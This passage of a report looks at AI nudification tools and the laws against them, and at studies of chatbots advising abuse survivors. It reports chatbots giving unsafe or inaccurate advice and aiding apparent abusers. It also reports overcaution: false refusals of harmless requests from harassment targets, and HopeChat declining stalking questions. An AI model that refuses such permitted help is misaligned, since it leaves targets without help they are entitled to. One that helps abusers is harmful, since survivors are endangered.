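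The decoy measured demand, but it couldn't show whether another service had already turned these visitors away. Other evidence of displacement is more direct. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models that reproduce real people's likenesses. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

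Something similar may have happened in the app stores. In November 2025 the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) found no apps in Apple's and Google's stores that specifically offered to undress people, and concluded that the stores had apparently managed to ban them. A Google search still led straight to nudification websites. By June 2026 researchers at Cornell and Georgetown had tested 155 face-swapping apps in the same stores and found that 109 could make fake nudes, according to beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026). These apps presented themselves as playful photo editors, so Apple and Google had evidently been better at removing apps that advertised nudification than apps that were capable of it.

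This evidence shows that a determined person can find another tool, but not that everyone does. On X, a user could see other people altering women's photographs and do the same in a few seconds. After a refusal, he has to find a website, upload the picture and perhaps pay. If that takes ten minutes and the picture costs 50 cents, the fake costs him about $3.80, valuing his time at the $20 an hour assumed in the earlier cost model. Anyone to whom the fake is worth less than that will stop. Indian fact-checkers noticed a fall in voice cloning when ElevenLabs began charging a dollar a month, which fits this pattern.

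In a hypothetical case, 1,000 men would use a free tool built into a social network, 800 on impulse and 200 because they want to hurt a particular woman. If a refusal stops the first group and the second switches tools, the number of victims falls by 80%, but the 200 women with a determined enemy are no safer. Refusals could therefore prevent a great deal of abuse and still be nearly useless to a survivor whose former partner wants revenge. They would do more for a reporter who has annoyed thousands of strangers with one article.

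Researchers could measure how many refused users switch to other tools. X blocked the feature in some countries but not others, so if refused users move elsewhere, visits to nudification sites should rise where it is blocked and stay level where it is not. Researchers could also record volunteers' browsing to see how often someone who meets a refusal opens another tool within the hour. Both methods would miss people who run an open-weight model at home, which leaves no web traffic, so the results would overstate how effective refusals are.

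Helplines could measure this better by recording how many new victims contact them each month and, if the victim knows, which tool made the picture. If the pictures disappear from one platform but the number of new victims stays the same, most attackers have probably moved to other tools. A lasting fall in new victims would suggest that many have stopped, provided that women are still as willing to ask for help.

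### Bans on nudification tools

The EU and the United Kingdom have both gone beyond voluntary refusals. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act in July 2026 and banned nudification tools, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) explains. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

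The EU ban on AI nudification apps prohibits companies from marketing AI systems in the EU for making sexual images of people without their consent. It also covers general systems that lack reasonable safety measures against this, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second rule matters more for chatbots such as Grok, because it makes refusal a legal duty. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of acceptable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

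*EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that consent must be explicit, informed and freely given. A company can rarely verify such consent from an uploaded photograph, so the simplest way to comply may be to refuse every sexual edit of a real person. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

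On the afternoon the EU's ban on AI nudification took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The exception was a site governed by Estonian law. The figures come from research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. One afternoon is too short to test any law, but the operators had known the date for months, and most of them evidently didn't fear the ban.

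The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, of which just over 6 million came from the EU. If regulators blocked all of them across the EU, about five-sixths of the traffic would continue, and users elsewhere could still digitally undress European women. The Commission has also sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep such tools from spreading. These requests may achieve more than fines, because the companies have offices in Europe and send the sites some of their customers.

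British law targets both the user and the supplier. Parliament made it an offence in 2025 to create or request a fake intimate image without consent, but the government brought the offence into force only after the Grok controversy, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). A British user who posts a woman's photograph on 4chan and asks strangers to undress her can therefore commit a crime even if he never uses an AI tool.

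Since 29 June 2026 it has also been an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for generating such images, with a maximum sentence of three years. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers a tool if a reasonable person would consider it to be for that use. Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent, which gives makers of general image software a strong reason to install safeguards. The offence also covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies, but the police would find it much harder to reach a foreign operator abroad. The Home Office published guidance for officers in October, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

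The Next Web argues that bans on nudification apps miss the models on Hugging Face, which have no brand or store page and can reappear in a new app. Defenders of open-source software reply that hosting models is not the same as building or selling nudification tools, and that holding hosts responsible would, by the same reasoning, make every cloud company responsible for what its customers do.

The British Act defines a tool to include programs and electronic information, so a model file adapted for nudification could qualify. A website that stores such a file for a user commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. A journalist who discovers a model trained on her face, or anyone else who discovers it, can therefore tell the host in writing what the file is, and the host can then no longer rely on ignorance.

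## Can AI models help people who are being harassed?

People who are being harassed can use the same chatbots as their attackers. A survivor who can't get an appointment at a technology clinic can describe her problem to a chatbot the same evening, and a reporter with 300 hostile messages can ask one to sort them. Most of the evidence is about survivors asking chatbots for help.

### Survivors' questions, graded by experts

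Researchers in New York and Wisconsin collected 1,183 questions for *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, published in February 2026. They took 431 from earlier studies of survivors and the rest from Reddit and Quora. They kept only those that involved a partner, technology and a request for technical help, and from these chose 193 that covered 17 types of abuse. In 54 of the 193, the person asking seemed to want to abuse a partner.

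The researchers put the questions to two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and to two chatbots for survivors of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee, which are built on Claude and GPT. They told the general-purpose models to act as an advocate who puts the victim's safety first, which most users wouldn't think to do.

Two researchers then compared each answer with trusted sources, such as guides from victims' organisations. They graded GPT-4o's answers to all 139 genuine questions and 43 answers from each of the other models. Of these 268 answers, 81% were inaccurate or incomplete and 60% lacked an important safety warning. The test was strict because one missing fact made an answer incomplete. The specialised chatbots did no better overall. The researchers rated 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, compared with 54% of GPT-4o's.

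No model refused to help a survivor, but all four also gave help that an abuser could use. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the questions that seemed to come from abusers.

The researchers also asked 114 people who had experienced such abuse to rate some of the answers. Most felt at least somewhat confident that they could follow the advice. Participants were most confident about Aimee's answers, although the experts had found those the least safe. Readers can judge whether instructions are clear but may not notice a missing warning.

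Many participants thought of the danger themselves, and fear of escalation came up 72 times in their comments. One, whose spouse paid the phone bill, said getting a separate plan "could lead to an argument as to WHY I want to do it". Others found the answers too long, and one of Ruth's answers was 692 words.

### Newer models

*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* tested five chatbots in September 2025 on 50 questions from Reddit's stalking forum. It used the free web versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two chatbots for survivors, Ruth and HopeChat, without special instructions. Of the 250 answers, 16.8% fully matched experts' reference answers, and 19.6% contained advice that could increase the danger, alert the abuser or destroy evidence.

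The drop from the earlier study's 60% to 19.6% isn't evidence of progress, because the 60% includes answers that merely left out a warning, while the 19.6% covers only harmful recommendations. Searching the web wasn't clearly safer, since 17.3% of the relevant pages that Google returned contained damaging advice. The general-purpose chatbots gave concrete steps far more often than web pages did, which makes both good and bad advice easier to follow.

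*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions about privacy, safety and security, asking each one five times. Experts wrote a marking scheme for every question, with points for including important facts and avoiding known errors. The average score was 82%, but 14% of the answers scored below 65%. The most serious failures occurred when the user was in danger at home. When asked how to hide from an abuser, one model suggested visiting a shop in disguise because "abusers rarely go to stores midday".

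Most of the researchers work at Google, and a Google model did the marking. But its marks agreed closely with those of human experts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.0 scored highest. None of these three evaluations covers the stronger models that companies have released since. Within HelpBench, however, newer versions weren't reliably better. Scores within a model family mostly changed by between −3 and +2 percentage points from one version to the next, except for Qwen, which gained 16 points.

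### Which errors are dangerous

Some of the bad advice is useless. All four models in the February study sometimes recommended a VPN against spyware, though a VPN does nothing about a program already on the phone. Such advice wastes time and money and may make a survivor feel safer than she is. Other advice can put her in more danger or cause her to lose a court case.

| Advice | What can go wrong |
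|---|---|
| Change every password now | The abuser notices and may become violent |
| Reset the phone | The evidence disappears, and spyware can return if she restores her old apps from a backup |
| Destroy a GPS tracker | The abuser sees that it has stopped, and she has nothing to show the police |
| Unblock him on Facebook to recover old messages | He can contact her again, and Facebook makes her wait 48 hours before she can block him again |
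| Use a GPS jammer | Jamming is illegal in the United States |

The researchers who ran the September test recommend that chatbots separate low-risk steps from steps that an abuser could notice or that can't be undone. Until chatbots do this reliably, survivors can ask which steps the abuser might notice and what evidence each step would destroy. They still need to check the plan with an advocate, because many answers in the February study lacked a warning even with the safety instruction.

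### Who else can read the conversation

A survivor's conversation with a chatbot can reveal more to an abuser than a list of her web searches, because it may contain her account of the violence, the evidence she has collected and the day she plans to leave. He can read all of it if he can unlock her phone or log in to her account from his own computer. Some chatbots also store details from one conversation and use them in another, so deleting a single chat may not remove every trace. A suddenly empty history could also make him suspicious.

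None of the three evaluations measured how often abusers read these conversations, but the February study describes the same weakness in encrypted messaging apps, which all four models recommended. Encryption protects a message in transit, but not from someone who can open the phone. Disappearing messages help only if the abuser isn't saving copies.

A survivor who asks an AI model for help is safer using an account her abuser doesn't know about, on a device he has never handled, such as a library computer or a phone borrowed from a clinic. A private browsing window won't protect her if spyware is recording her screen. It is also safer to leave out names, addresses and dates, because the company that runs the model may keep the conversation.

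### OlimpIA in Mexico

OlimpIA is a chatbot for people facing digital sexual violence, such as the publication of intimate pictures. It is named after the Mexican activist Olimpia Coral. After someone shared an intimate video of her in 2013, the authorities told her they could do little because the violence was virtual. She campaigned for the law that has made such acts punishable by up to six years in prison across Mexico since 2021.

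A Latin American network of "digital defenders", activists who advise victims, runs a chatbot with the technology company AuraChat.Ai, according to Paris Peace Forum's *#LeyOlimpI.A* (2025). It works through WhatsApp and offers emotional support, legal information, safety advice and referrals to local advocates and lawyers. *Deepfake Abuse and Gendered Digital Creative Violence* (Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka, 2026) reports that legal and psychological experts regularly check its answers. As with any other chatbot, an abuser who shares a survivor's phone could read the conversation, which stays in her WhatsApp history.

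The activists could handle about 100 consultations a month before they launched the chatbot OlimpIA in September 2024, and more than 1,300 a month afterwards, according to *AI chatbot helps victims of digital sexual violence in Latin America*, an AFP report published by eNCA. A co-founder said that the chatbot had dealt with more than 8,000 cases by the spring of 2025. These figures show that many people wanted help, but not how many got a picture removed, filed a complaint or felt better.

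In *Innovaciones con inteligencia artificial*, a review for the Inter-American Development Bank, Suaya, Bustelo and Martínez (2025) found little rigorous evidence about the effects of OlimpIA or similar chatbots. Arora and colleagues interviewed 12 people in Mexico, six of them survivors, and present one survivor's gratitude as evidence that the approach works. But she seems to be thanking Coral herself, who had publicised her case. Google funded the fieldwork and employs one of the three researchers.

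Even perfect legal advice could have only a limited effect, because about 95% of the 3,205 investigations into digital sexual violence that Mexico City's authorities opened between 2020 and 2024 never reached a judge. A useful evaluation would follow OlimpIA's users for several months and compare them with people who went to the same activists without using the chatbot.

### Refusals that turn the target away

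Suppose a reporter receives 40 messages that contain slurs and describe how the senders would rape and kill her. She pastes them into a chatbot and asks for a dated summary for the police. The model refuses because of the violent language. Her request was harmless, so this is a false refusal, and she has to reread the messages to write the summary herself.

In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detoxification*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) measured a related failure, in which models wrongly refuse to detoxify a hateful text, meaning to rewrite it politely while keeping its meaning. They treat each request as an instruction plus a piece of text, and they classify a refusal as false if the instruction is acceptable, however vile the text is.

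In one study, nine models received roughly 47,000 English texts from three collections. The rate of false refusals ranged from 2.7% to 16.9% on one collection and from 3.7% to 20.1% on another, depending on the model. It reached 32.5% on the third, which contains many more names of social groups. Swear words had less effect on refusals than how hateful the text was overall.

Refusals also varied with the subject of the abuse. Texts about nationality made up 1.63 times as large a share of the refused texts as of the whole collection. The ratio was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender. If summaries follow the same pattern, a model would refuse to help an exiled activist more often than a woman who receives sexist insults.

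The reporter's request also combines a harmless instruction with abusive text, but the refusal rates may not apply to it. A model that detoxifies a text has to express a hateful idea in polite words, which it has some reason to refuse, while a summary for the police only describes what others wrote. Im and colleagues also counted an answer as a refusal if it did the job but added a moral lecture, which the reporter could delete. But her messages contain threats against a real person, which may trigger safeguards that a general insult doesn't. The models tested were also small or old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, so current chatbots may refuse less often.

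Translating the texts into Chinese, detoxifying them and translating them back cut the rate of false refusals from 11.78% to 1.09%. This method doesn't suit evidence, because the exact words of a threat can matter in court. The reporter could instead explain her purpose before pasting the messages, or ask for a list of dates, senders and types of threat. Either way, she should keep the originals and have someone check the summary, since one invented date could make the police doubt the rest.

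Some chatbots turn people away because of the topic. HopeChat declined questions about stalking and harassment that didn't mention domestic violence, although a woman being stalked may not know who is following her. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to suicidal users, distinguishes refusing harmful assistance from refusing to engage with someone who needs help. A chatbot could likewise refuse to write a threatening reply to a harasser but still help his target report him.

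### Sorting messages so the target needn't read them

Platforms' comment filters hide abuse, but a person being harassed may also need to know whether any of it contains a credible threat. A language model could sort the messages into threats, insults, published private details and ordinary criticism, so that the target or a friend only has to read those that need action.

There is little direct evidence on how well this works. The researchers who studied the stalking forum used a small open-weight model to label posts by the technology involved, such as email or location tracking. On 395 posts that people had also labelled, the model's scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, where 1 means no errors. But victims wrote those posts to explain what was happening to them. Harassers' messages may be harder to classify because they can be sarcastic or deliberately vague.

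In 2023, the equality ministry of the Mexican state of Jalisco introduced OlivIA for Her, a program that transcribes women's testimony during interviews with psychologists or lawyers and classifies it. Officials reported that it automated about 40% of case records in its first year, but Suaya and colleagues note that nobody has formally evaluated it.

Even a fairly accurate model would miss some threats. Suppose 20 of a reporter's 1,000 messages are serious threats, and the model catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 18 threats and 49 other messages, so she or a friend would read 67 messages instead of 1,000. But two threats would remain among the 933 messages that nobody reads. Telling the model to flag anything doubtful would catch more threats but leave more messages to read.

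A model can't recognise an abuser's coded threats, such as a mention of the street where he once attacked his partner, unless she explains them. She could give it a list of names, places and phrases that frighten her, but that list would be dangerous if the abuser found it. A friend or advocate who knows her history could sort her messages on their own device and check a sample of those the model has marked as harmless.
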